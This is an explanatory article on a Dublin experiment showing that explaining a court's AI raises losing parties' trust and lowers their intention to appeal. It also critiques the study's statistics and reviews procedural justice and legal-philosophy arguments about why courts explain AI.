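# Explaining AI to people who lose in court: the Dublin study of trust and appeals

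## How courts use AI and why losing parties accept or challenge rulings

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported that people who imagined losing a court case trusted the ruling more and were less inclined to appeal if they received an explanation of the AI that had helped the judge. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the researchers attributed this to people feeling fairly treated and, above all, respected.

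The participants, 859 adults in the UK, imagined an AI-assisted ruling, in which a human judge decides the case using a recommendation, summary or draft from an AI system. The study did not cover rulings made by AI alone. To interpret the result, readers need to know roughly what AI does in courts now and what psychologists have learned since the 1970s about people who lose.

### What the software does

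Much of courts' use of AI is clerical, such as transcribing hearings, redacting names, putting events in date order and summarizing long files. Other uses are closer to the decision itself, including legal research, drafting reasons, producing risk scores and recommending outcomes. The two groups overlap, because a summary that leaves out a fact can also influence a judge.

The best-studied example is the risk score in American criminal courts. A judge deciding on bail, a sentence or parole may see a score from a tool such as COMPAS, which a private company sells, or the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or offend again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that most of these tools are older statistical formulas, not machine learning. Their accuracy is middling. One systematic review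 of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The value is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend or abscond than to one who did not. Judges often override the scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

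Courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, use the software at a later stage, after the judge has reached an initial decision. A large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) then drafts the reasons, and the judge revises the draft. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li studied the practice in 2024, and Sargeant (2026) summarises their findings in *Artificial intelligence & justice*. The courts use the system in almost every type of civil case. Judges find it most helpful for moderately difficult cases, since they already have templates for the simple ones and the model performs poorly on the hardest. Liu and Li warn that the model supplies arguments for whatever the judge already thought, so the judge loses the check of having to write out the reasons and perhaps finding that they are unsound.

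Brian Barry, a law professor whose work Trinity College Dublin has profiled, cites a German court that has begun using AI to prepare template text for judgments in air passengers' claims.

### Courts in the UK

Judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, on their official computer platform since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm using it in a reported decision. The judge said Copilot had summarised the parties' documents but that the judge had done all the weighing personally. Sargeant reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described other uses: transcribing, searching emails and files, checking draft judgments for inconsistencies, and looking for combinations of details that might identify someone in an anonymised judgment.

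AI is meant to "support but not replace judicial decision-making", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges must review, verify and approve every output, remain accountable for it, and use only approved tools with web access switched off. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for judges, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), covers biased training data, confidentiality and hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs.

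The limits on using these tools for legal work are less settled. The law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains that judges have been officially advised that AI can help with summaries and administration, and warned against using it for legal research or analysis. In June 2026, however, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, announced AI tools for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes (Computer Weekly, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*, 2026). The tasks the government plans to test include legal research, analysing case material and identifying cases that are ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court*. Testing these uses does not necessarily contradict the advice, but it suggests that the limits are changing.

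Government policy also promotes the use of AI. The priorities of the Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) are to improve governance and infrastructure, embed AI across the justice system, and invest in staff and partners. According to the plan's website, the ministry aims to introduce secure office tools in 2025, extend AI to case handling in 2026 and make it part of daily work "from decisions to operations" by 2027. The ministry also states there, as a principle, that AI should support human judgment, not replace it. Scotland has been more cautious, and its courts service stated in April 2025 that it was neither using nor considering AI for any form of judicial decision-making.

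The effect of these tools on the people whose cases pass through the system is mostly unknown. The fullest account is Sargeant's review, which the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, commissioned and published in July 2026. It deals mainly with civil, family and administrative justice. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in or next to UK justice settings, of which 27 were live, 12 were in pilots and 6 were still exploratory. Only 7 of the 45 have a published evaluation, and 22 of the 27 live tools have none. Some bodies may have run internal assessments without publishing them, so more tools may have been tested than these figures show. Human review, the safeguard that official policy relies on most, is no better documented. Developers describe human review for 17 tools, say that 10 work without it and leave the matter unclear for the other 18. Even for the 17, the descriptions cover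 how the tools were designed, not what busy staff do in practice.

Sargeant calls the largest hole in the evidence a measurement gap. She found no study of how AI affected people in the UK whose own matters it helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluators mostly asked the staff who operate the tools about time saved and satisfaction with the output. Of the 48 UK studies that met her criteria, 31 were chiefly about efficiency and 26 did not address outcomes for users. The evidence on how people in Britain react to AI in their own cases therefore comes from people who imagine having such a case. The Dublin experiment adds to that kind of evidence but does not close the gap.

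### Why a loser might accept a ruling

How people feel about a ruling depends on more than whether they won. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, gave the first systematic evidence of this in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one of their laboratory experiments, students competed as mock companies, and one side was then accused of spying on the other. The researchers varied both the verdict and the kind of trial. In some trials each side had its own lawyer to gather and present evidence; in others a single investigator worked for the judge. Students thought the trials with separate lawyers were fairer, even when the verdict went against them.

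Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing two kinds of control. Decision control is the power to settle the result, and process control is the power to choose and present the evidence on which someone else will settle it. They argued that people in a dispute will give up decision control if they keep process control. In their account, people want process control because it gives them a better chance of getting the result they deserve.

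In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also value being heard for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could speak about the work they were to do before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards could not change anything, but they still rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, though less fair than those who spoke beforehand. Control over the decision explains why speaking beforehand seemed fairer than speaking afterwards, but not why speaking afterwards seemed fairer than staying silent. Lind and Tyler's explanation was that people infer their standing from how a procedure treats them. They take a court's willingness to listen to them or dismiss them as a sign of whether it regards them as full members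 of the community.

This line of work produced the four elements of procedural justice that researchers now usually measure. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from what is decided. Voice is the chance to tell one's side. Neutrality means that the decision-maker applies the same rules to everyone and relies on facts. Respect covers courtesy and regard for a person's rights. The fourth element, trustworthy motives, is the sense that the authority is sincerely trying to do right by the people in front of it.

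The theory predicts that losers who think the procedure was fair will accept a ruling more readily than losers who do not, though even those who feel fairly treated may be unhappy with it. One reason is that a losing party can seldom tell whether the ruling was correct, because the law is technical, the evidence was in dispute, and the loser is hardly impartial. They can see how the court behaved, so they use that to judge the quality of the result. The other reason is that losing in public damages a person's standing, and respectful treatment lessens the damage. Tyler's interviews with Chicago residents, the basis of *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), also connected fair procedure to perceived legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people should obey it.

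AI can undermine all four elements. A party may wonder whether the judge read their statement or only a summary of it, and whether the court used the software to decide the case correctly or just to finish it faster. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) found such worries in two experiments, which Sargeant describes, where people in the UK read about a benefits tribunal. In one experiment, with 1,186 participants, some read that the judge had used AI, but only to summarise the documents. Of these, 21.7% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9% of those who read about the ordinary procedure. Respondents often called the tool a shortcut, or a threat to dignity and to careful human attention.

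The British participants' distrust may not be universal. Brian Flanagan and colleagues (2025) ran a nationally representative survey experiment with 2,246 people in Kenya and found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between a judge who used a human clerk's legal analysis and one who used an AI's. Sargeant wonders whether the British distrust reflects local institutions or the wording of the scenarios. Both Kenyan groups also read about a judge who had help, whereas the British control group read about the ordinary procedure, so the British participants may have disliked partly the delegation rather than the AI.

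An explanation of the AI might repair some of this damage. If it arrives with the ruling, it gives the loser no control over the evidence and no chance to speak, so on Thibaut and Walker's account it should help little. On Lind and Tyler's account it could help much more, because taking the trouble to explain shows respect and may also make the court's motives look better. The Dublin researchers' emphasis on respect fits Lind and Tyler's account.

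### Trust, explanations and appeals

The Dublin researchers measured two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence that a process is competent and reliable. Affective trust is emotional confidence in a process or the people who run it. The distinction was familiar from workplace research, where Daniel McAllister (1995) used it to describe how managers rely on one another. A person can have one kind of trust without the other, for example by believing that a court's software makes few mistakes but still feeling uneasy that it had any part in their case.

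The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation. A process explanation describes how the AI system works in general. For example, the system might compare the papers in a case with earlier rulings and suggest a result for the judge to consider. An outcome explanation describes how the system reached its recommendation in a particular case. If a tenant sued to recover a deposit and lost, the system's reasons might be that the tenant had no photographs of the flat and had left unpaid bills. The judge's own reasons may differ from both explanations, because a judge can reject a recommendation, as American judges often do with risk scores, or agree with it on other grounds. In either case, even a perfect account of the software would not explain why the tenant lost.

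A system's trustworthiness is whether it deserves trust, regardless of how much people trust it. In a small study by Margaret Hagan (2024), which Sargeant reviews, fifteen American adults used Google's Bard chatbot to deal with a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6 during the exercise. They did not notice the problems in its output, which included invented legal cases and referrals to organisations in the wrong jurisdiction. With fifteen people the exact figures mean little, but the example shows that a higher trust score, in a courtroom study or anywhere else, is not evidence that the software is any good.

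An appeal is a request to a higher court to review a lower court's decision. It is one form of contestation, which also includes disputing the evidence or reasoning while a case is still going on. In most civil cases in England and Wales, the appeal court reviews the decision without hearing the evidence again, and intervenes if the decision was wrong or if a serious procedural irregularity made it unjust. The loser usually needs permission to appeal, which requires a real prospect of success or some other compelling reason, and ordinarily has 21 days to ask for it. Appeals also cost money, and an appellant who loses again may have to pay the other side's costs. A person who tells a researcher that they would appeal would therefore still have to take several steps to do so. The two grounds for appeal also require different information. A loser who suspects that the judge followed a bad recommendation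 needs to know how the system arrived at it, while one who suspects that the court should never have used the system in that way needs to know what the system is and what it did.

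## What the study did and what it found

In the Dublin study, the 859 people who imagined losing in court fell into three groups. One read a process explanation of the AI, another read an outcome explanation, and the third got no explanation. Participants rated their cognitive trust, their affective trust and their intention to appeal on seven-point scales. The researchers also measured how fair the procedure seemed to participants, including how respected they felt.

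This is a vignette experiment, in which people respond to a situation they imagine being in. The method gives researchers more control than they would have in a real court, where people who lose differ in the strength of their claims, in what they stood to lose and in whether they had a lawyer. A court that explains its software may also treat people better in other ways. A vignette can hold all of that constant and change only the text about the AI. If the texts are assigned at random, the groups should be alike on average, and a large difference in their answers must come from the text. The researchers do not mention random assignment in their announcement, but it is standard in studies of this kind, and the claim that explanations increase trust depends on it.

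### The announcement and the paper

The figures come from a press release that ResponseSource distributed on 10 November 2026 for BlueSky Education, a publicity firm for universities and business schools. The release does not give the paper's title or journal, but it offers a copy by email. It quotes one researcher, Marius Claudy, an associate professor of marketing at University College Dublin's Smurfit business school, and does not name his colleagues at Trinity.

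The paper is probably Brian Barry's "Explanation matters". His Trinity College Dublin staff profile, *Professor Brian Barry*, lists it as a 2025 conference paper on how explanations affect trust and perceptions of procedural justice in AI-assisted judicial decision-making. The topic, the variables and Barry's post at Trinity all match the release, but neither document refers to the other, so it is still an inference that they describe the same study.

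Barry presented the paper at a workshop for a themed issue of the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. Under the call for papers, *Towards Trustworthy and Responsible AI in Adjudication* (2025), final versions were due by 1 December 2025 and would be peer reviewed and published open access. If the study went through that process, outside reviewers have examined its methods, but the release does not mention peer review.

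Barry and Claudy had been planning experiments like this for some time. FindAPhD's *Trust and acceptance of AI legal decision-making technologies in court systems* describes a doctoral project that the two advertised while Barry was still at Technological University Dublin. The project was to include a survey of lawyers and the public and a series of controlled experiments, and one of its aims was to examine how perceptions of procedural fairness influence trust. In 2021, Barry also presented an experiment on the acceptance of AI in court. The advertisement makes it unlikely that the researchers thought of fairness as an explanation only after seeing their results, but it does not show that they expected respect to matter more than the other elements of fairness.

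The release omits much that a reader would need to check the analysis, including the size of each group, the spread of the answers, the wording of the questions and how the researchers recruited participants. It also does not specify what kind of case people imagined losing, and they might answer very differently about a parking fine than about a custody dispute. Most importantly, it does not include the text of the explanations. A process explanation could describe the software neutrally, or it could add that the system is accurate and that a judge checks everything it produces. In the second case, some of the gain in trust would come from the reassurance rather than from understanding how the AI works.

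### The averages

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 | +1.40 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 | +0.88 |
| Intention to appeal (process explanation) | 5.26 | 4.46 | −0.80 |
| Intention to appeal (outcome explanation) | 5.26 | 4.33 | −0.93 |

These are differences between groups of people, although the release describes them as increases and falls. No participant reported their trust both before and after reading an explanation. The release gives only one figure for each kind of trust with an explanation, presumably an average over both explanation groups. It reports that both explanations raised both kinds of trust significantly, but not which had the larger effect.

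Seven-point scales usually run from 1 to 7, with a neutral midpoint of 4. If these did, people who got no explanation were clearly distrustful on both measures. With an explanation, cognitive trust ended up just above neutral and affective trust stayed below it. The release's headline, that people trust unfavourable AI-assisted decisions if someone explains how the AI works, is therefore too strong. "Distrust them less" would be closer. (On a scale from 0 to 6 the midpoint would be 3, and the headline would look better.)

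Average intention to appeal was above the midpoint in all three groups, so the average participant leaned towards appealing even after an explanation. The averages do not show how many people switched from leaning towards an appeal to leaning against one. A fall of 0.80 could mean that nearly everyone became a little less determined to appeal, or that one person in five dropped by four points and the rest did not change.

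A rough estimate of how many people leaned towards appealing requires the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The release does not report it, but 1.5 is a reasonable guess for a seven-point scale. If the answers also followed a bell curve, about 80% of people without an explanation would have leaned towards appealing, compared with about 62% with a process explanation and 59% with an outcome explanation. Explanations would have moved roughly one person in five across the midpoint, but a majority would still have leaned towards appealing.

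Psychology researchers often express effects in standard deviations, and by convention call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On the same guess, the effect would be about 0.9 for cognitive trust, about 0.6 for affective trust, and between 0.5 and just over 0.6 for intention to appeal. These are substantial effects for a short text. The wider the actual spread of answers, the smaller they would be.

The largest gain was in cognitive trust, which is a little odd, because describing how a system works, or how it reached one recommendation, does not show how often it is right. Unless the explanations included accuracy figures, participants who rated the process as more reliable had no direct evidence that it was. They may have reasoned that a court with something to hide would not have explained itself, or a good impression of the court may have led them to think better of its software.

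### Did it matter which explanation people read?

Intention to appeal was 0.13 lower among people who read the outcome explanation than among those who read the process explanation. The data probably do not support the conclusion that courts should explain the particular case rather than the system in general.

Any two groups will differ a little by chance, even if both read the same text. The standard error measures how large such accidental differences typically are. For two groups of equal size it is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of 2/n, where n is the number of people in each group. If the researchers split 859 people equally, n is about 286. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the result is

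1.5 × √(2/286) ≈ 0.125

The gap of 0.13 is therefore about one standard error. If the two explanations had the same effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear in about three studies out of ten. The 95% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus about two standard errors, runs from 0.12 in favour of the process explanation to 0.38 in favour of the outcome explanation.

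This conclusion does not depend much on the guess about the standard deviation. The gap would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only if the standard deviation were below about 0.8, which would mean that people agreed unusually closely. The fall of 0.80 between no explanation and a process explanation would be significant at any possible standard deviation. On a scale from 1 to 7 the standard deviation cannot exceed 3, which would happen if half the participants chose 1 and half chose 7. Even then, with groups of roughly equal size, the standard error would be 0.25, less than a third of the fall, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the main result.

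These results don't prove that the two explanations work equally well. Under the same assumptions, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.35 of a point, and one explanation could easily have a smaller advantage than that.

A process explanation contains nothing about the loser's own case, yet it produced 0.80 of the 0.93-point fall in intention to appeal that the outcome explanation produced. It cannot have done so by showing people that their case was weak, as an outcome explanation might by telling a tenant that the missing photographs counted against them. Either the two explanations lowered the intention to appeal for different reasons and happened to do so by similar amounts, or most of the effect came from something they had in common.

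### The role of respect

The researchers think respect is the common element. In the release, Claudy says explanations matter because they help people understand how AI works and because they "signal that the court respects people's need to understand". The evidence for the second reason is a mediation analysis, a statistical estimate of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. According to the release, respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

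The release does not describe the calculation, but it usually starts with the total effect, which here is the difference in trust between people who got an explanation and people who did not. For cognitive trust, that difference is 1.40 points. Researchers then estimate how much the explanation raised the intermediate variable, here how respected people felt. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised respect by 1.5 points.

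They then compare people who read the same text to see how strongly feeling respected is associated with trust. Suppose that each additional point of respect goes with 0.6 points more trust. The effect through respect is then 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.90 points. The remaining 0.50 points of the 1.40-point total are the direct effect, which covers every other route from explanation to trust. Dividing 0.90 by 1.40 gives 64%, which is within the range that the release reports. Researchers usually repeat the calculation on thousands of random resamples of their data to see how uncertain the estimate is.

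The 61 to 72% is a share of the difference between the groups' average trust. It does not mean that 61 to 72% of participants trusted the ruling because they felt respected, or that respect explains that much of the variation in trust between individuals. The release gives no reason for the range, though the lower and upper figures may belong to different kinds of trust or explanation. It also gives no similar estimate for the intention to appeal, so it does not establish that respect is why fewer people wanted to appeal.

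According to the release, respect was the strongest driver, which implies that the researchers compared it with other elements of procedural justice. How they did so affects what the percentage means. If they put all the elements into one analysis, the shares are parts of a single total. But people who feel respected by a court also tend to think it neutral and well-meaning, so small changes in the data or the questions can shift much of one element's share to another. If the researchers analysed each element separately, the shares overlap and can add up to more than 100%. Respect could then account for 61 to 72% and neutrality for, say, 55%.

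A more basic problem, which affects nearly all studies of this type, is that the researchers controlled who got an explanation but not who felt respected. People with more faith in courts will tend to give high ratings for both respect and trust, whatever text they read. So even if feeling respected had no effect on trust, the researchers would still find that the two go together among people who read the same text. If the explanation also made people feel more respected, they would then attribute part of its effect on trust to respect. Random assignment does not solve this, because it makes the groups comparable with one another, while this step compares people within a group.

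The influence could also run the other way, since someone who decides that the process is reliable may conclude that the court treated them decently. Participants presumably answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so a general good impression could have raised all their ratings together. The questions may also overlap in meaning, because emotional confidence in a court is close to feeling respected by it. These problems could exaggerate the role of respect, but if the questions measured respect poorly, the analysis would tend to understate it.

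A better test would vary respect directly. Some people who lost could get a courteous letter that acknowledges their disappointment and their right to understand the ruling, but contains no information about the AI. Others could get full information in a curt, bureaucratic letter. If respect accounts for most of the effect, the courteous letter should raise trust nearly as much as the explanations did, and the curt one should raise it much less. Until someone runs such an experiment, respect is a plausible account of the Dublin result. It fits the theory of procedural justice and the finding that an explanation with nothing about the person's own case worked about as well as one about that case.

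### Missing comparisons

The release describes three groups, all of which imagined losing with AI involved, and mentions none that imagined losing before a judge working without AI. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much damage the AI did and how much of it the explanations repaired, since people who lose often want to appeal no matter who decided the case. If people who lost before an unaided judge would have scored 4.4 on intention to appeal, the explanations brought that intention back to its normal level, but if they would have scored 3.5, the explanations repaired only about half of the damage.

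A human-only group would also help show whether the presence or absence of the judge's reasons affected the results. Judges normally explain their rulings, but it is unclear from the release whether participants saw any reasons from the judge. If they did not, people in the third group imagined losing without being told why, which is unusual in a real court and would annoy almost anyone. The outcome explanation may then have partly substituted for the judge's reasons. Explaining the AI might add much less in a court where the judge had already given good reasons.

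The release also doesn't mention anyone who imagined winning. That is understandable, since the researchers were interested in people who lose, but it leaves open whether explanations matter especially to those people or raise everyone's trust by a similar amount. It also leaves no way to compare the effect of an explanation with the effect of the result. In an online experiment with 929 people on AI systems that allocate resources, the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer found that whether people got a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of how much they trusted the system and how fair they thought it was.

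Another possibility is that almost any extra text would have raised trust. The explanation groups read something that the third group did not, and getting any text at all may have made the court seem more careful. Researchers can test this by giving a comparison group an irrelevant text of the same length, such as one about how the court stores its files. If that text raised trust as much as the explanations did, the increase would not be evidence that people wanted to understand the AI. The release does not mention such a group.

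No group appears to have received both explanations, although a court could easily provide both. The second might add little if both work by making people feel respected, but the effects might add up if one addresses worries about the system and the other addresses worries about the case.

The release also does not mention preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This is meant to stop them from trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks best. The omission is a minor concern for the main differences, which are too large to result from a few convenient choices. It matters more for the mediation result, because researchers have to decide which elements of fairness to include, how to measure them and whether to analyse them together. The full paper may well report a preregistration, or some of the missing groups, since press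 releases leave out a lot.

### From an imagined loss to a real one

The participants did not have their homes or money at stake, and they had not waited months for a hearing, paid a lawyer or described painful experiences to a judge. It is unclear which way this biases the result. People who lose real cases may be too angry for a few paragraphs about software to make a difference. But they also have much more reason to read those paragraphs closely, and may be more grateful for them or more alert to evasions. Sargeant found no study of people in the UK whose own cases AI had helped to decide, so there are no British data to settle the question.

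The study also measured people's intentions at a single moment, and people often don't do what they intend. Someone who loses a real case has days or weeks to think, talk to friends and perhaps get legal advice. A lawyer might point out that the explanation describes a serious flaw, and the text that calmed the client at first would then become a reason to appeal.

All the participants were in the UK. Explanations may have more damage to repair there than in a country where people mind the AI less, and the results of Flanagan and colleagues suggest that Kenya may be such a country. People who trust their courts very little might also respond differently, because an explanation can signal respect only if the reader believes it is sincere.

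Barry now leads JUDGEASSIST, a larger project that could address some of these limits. The European Research Council is funding it with €2 million from 2026 to 2031. According to Trinity College Dublin's *About the Project*, it aims for courts to introduce AI tools for judges only when judges, lawyers and the public trust and accept them and believe the process is just. The team intends to agree on principles for such tools, turn those principles into technical standards and develop ways to test whether the standards satisfy them.

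The project covers AI systems that recommend sentences, assess the risk of violence by a partner, determine liability for road accidents and write the text of judgments, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Project Details*. The Dublin participants imagined an AI that made a recommendation, and an explanation that works for a recommendation may not suit the other uses. Barry has also suggested, in Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems*, that AI could act as a devil's advocate and test a judge's decision before the judge announces it. A losing party who learned that the judge had overruled the software's objections might become more inclined to appeal.

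Trinity College Dublin's *PhD Opportunity (Social Sciences)*, an advertisement for one of the project's doctoral posts, lists more controlled experiments, and interviews and surveys of judges, lawyers and the public about their experiences with AI in the justice system. The interviews and surveys could go beyond imagined cases if the team can find people who have been through a real one. The four-year post was due to begin in September 2026.

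## Three views of what an explanation is for

Whether the Dublin result is good news depends on why a court should explain its AI. Claudy and his colleagues see an explanation as a mark of respect that helps people accept a ruling. Many legal scholars instead think a court owes the losing party an explanation so that they can fight the ruling. Some lawyers think both views overlook that a person must be responsible for judging, and that describing the software can't replace that responsibility.

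A court can explain a ruling to persuade the losing party to accept it or to enable them to challenge it. One explanation can serve both aims, but they require different information. Suppose a tenant sued to recover a deposit and lost. If the court wants the tenant to accept the ruling, it will mention that experts tested the software and that the judge checked the recommendation. If it wants the tenant to be able to challenge the ruling, it will also disclose which documents the software relied on and that it often misreads scanned receipts, even though the tenant may then trust the ruling less. A court can persuade without saying anything false, but if it judges its explanations by how much trust they produce, it has a reason to leave out the software's problem with receipts.

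### Explaining to show respect

If explanations make losing parties feel respected, as Claudy argues, a court has a practical reason to provide them. It cannot supervise everyone who owes money under its rulings, so it relies on most of them to pay voluntarily. Tyler argues that they will be more willing to pay if fair treatment has led them to see the court as legitimate. Even a government that cares only about order therefore has a reason to treat people with respect.

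*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of evidence on procedural fairness. Of the studies it describes, the closest to a real appeal concerned American federal courts that sent civil cases to compulsory arbitration. The parties could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Lind and colleagues (1993) found that this choice was more closely related to how fair the parties thought the procedure was (standardised coefficient 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). A coefficient of 0.47 means that a difference of one standard deviation in perceived fairness goes with a difference of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance, if the other factors stay the same. Unlike the Dublin participants, these were real litigants with money at stake.

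There is a good case that respect makes people more willing to accept a ruling, but the case that it makes them obey one is weaker. In a California study by Tyler and Huo (2002), people's acceptance of legal authorities' decisions was related much more to trust in the authority (0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) than to the fairness of the outcome (0.09). When the researchers measured compliance directly, the figures were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07 respectively. Tyler and Huo suggest that fear of force makes people comply whatever they feel.

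Researchers also disagree about whether perceived fairness shapes legitimacy or the reverse. James Gibson (1989) argued that people who already think an institution legitimate tend to see its procedures as fair. In American survey data he found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions, and only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that this is expected if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, since 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. But the same product would appear if legitimacy caused both of the others. MacCoun thinks later evidence supports Tyler's interpretation and that the influence almost certainly runs both ways. That is another reason to expect explanations to do little for people who already distrust the courts.

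MacCoun also concludes from the same research that if people will accept a bad result because an authority treated them politely, they are open to "manipulation and exploitation". In one study from the review, Lind and colleagues (2000) surveyed 996 people who had been fired or laid off, and found that whether they sued was more closely related to how they were treated on the way out than to how much money they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure employees felt they had been treated honestly and respectfully. An employer might respond by treating people decently or by merely training managers to sound decent, and a court with a large backlog has the same choice.

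Ljubiša Metikoš and Iris van Domselaar, legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, apply this worry to AI in court in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025). They imagine a litigant whom the court invites to voice concerns about the software and then sends a friendly, readable explanation. The litigant feels respected, but the explanation misdescribes what the system did, and the system may be unjust. They call such explanations "procedural sedatives". *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012) makes a related argument about criminal law. It argues that a justice system's moral credibility depends on just results, while fair procedures give it legitimacy, and that the system should put moral credibility first in the uncommon case where it can effectively pursue only one.

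People may be harder to fool than this suggests. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and David Houston (2001), people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. Such evidence gives some protection, but not everyone has it. A losing party may know the facts of the dispute well and still not know whether the court's software works. MacCoun also finds this limit on the effect puzzling, since people in real trials hold strong views about the right verdict and still respond to how the court treats them.

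Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie offer a more philosophical reply, which they call a relational theory of procedural justice. It draws on Lind and Tyler's research but makes the moral claim that treating a litigant as an equal is part of what makes a procedure legitimate, not just a technique for winning acceptance. On this view, a court that fakes concern fails the litigant even if the litigant never finds out. The theory would answer MacCoun's worry if it also required explanations to be true. But Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that Meyerson and Mackenzie do not think conveying trustworthiness necessarily involves honesty. It requires people to feel that the authorities care about them and want to be fair, so the theory still allows much of the manipulation it was supposed to rule out.

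### Explaining so that the loser can challenge the ruling

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of AI, mainly so that they can contest decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar observe that the legislation does not state why contesting decisions matters, and they find three reasons in the philosophy of procedure. Letting litigants challenge a decision can correct errors, respect them as rational agents, and respect them as equal members of a community. The first reason has two versions, one concerned with costs and one with rights.

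The grounds have different implications for what a court should provide. It could give a process explanation, as with ADELE, or an outcome explanation, as with INACIA. ADELE is a pilot system that helps judges in Italy and Bulgaria predict the outcome of cases, but it cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction. INACIA is a Brazilian system that sorts cases by whether they are grounded in law and gives reasons for each classification. A court must also decide whether the explanation has to be faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the output, or only plausible.

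| Why a challenge matters | Which explanation | Must it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| It corrects errors, where that is worth the cost | Mostly outcome | Preferably, if not too expensive |
| It corrects errors, as the litigant's right | Outcome | Yes, unless rulings become less accurate |
| It respects a rational agent | Outcome | No, a plausible account is enough |
| It respects an equal member of the community | Outcome, in plain language | No |
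| Metikoš and van Domselaar's own position | Outcome | Yes, even at some cost in accuracy |

The cost version comes from Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. He argued that legal procedure should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the courts. Suppose explaining the AI in 10,000 small claims costs £20 each, or £200,000 in total. If losing parties use the explanations to correct 50 wrong rulings, each of which would have cost society £5,000, the benefit is £250,000 and the court should explain. If they correct only 30, the benefit is £150,000 and it should not. By this test, people with small claims are the first to lose their explanations. Metikoš and van Domselaar note, however, that one faulty system can affect thousands of minor cases at once, so the total cost may be large even when each dispute is small.

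Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, rejected this kind of trade. He thought that a person whom the law favours has a right to win, and that a wrong ruling does them a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot offset. He did not think anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure imaginable, and he left democratic politics to decide how much to spend on courts. On both versions of this view, an unfaithful explanation is of little use, because it may lead the loser to challenge a factor that barely affected the recommendation.

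Faithfulness matters less if the point of an explanation is to respect the litigant as a rational agent. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a court must let people take part in its reasoning, rather than treat them as objects to make decisions about. That requires reasons they can argue with. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) add that people already argue with reasons of uncertain origin. A judge's written opinion omits the judge's mood and upbringing, though either may have influenced the result, so they consider it a double standard to demand a machine's inner workings. They would accept an approximation, such as one from a method that changes the inputs slightly and checks how the output changes. In the tenant's case, that could mean deleting the unpaid bills to see whether the recommendation changes.

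The comparison with judges has a weakness. A judge's stated reasons are the official basis of the ruling, and an appeal court can overturn the ruling if those reasons are bad. An approximation of what software did has no such standing unless the judge adopts it. Metikoš and van Domselaar probably apply Zerilli's argument better when they say that judges should explain why they relied on a system's output, since the loser can then dispute those reasons.

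Respecting someone as a member of the community also requires giving them an explanation they can understand. A person who asks how the software applied the benefit rules to their case learns nothing useful from being told that it breaks text into tokens and runs those through a neural network. They may even conclude that the court only listens to people who know about computers.

Metikoš and van Domselaar build their own position on this last ground because it accounts for litigants' unequal money, time and knowledge. They add that litigants must have an effective chance to correct mistakes. They therefore require faithful outcome explanations and prefer simple models that experts can read directly, even where a complex model would be more accurate. They expect litigants with proper support to make up for some of the lost accuracy by catching errors.

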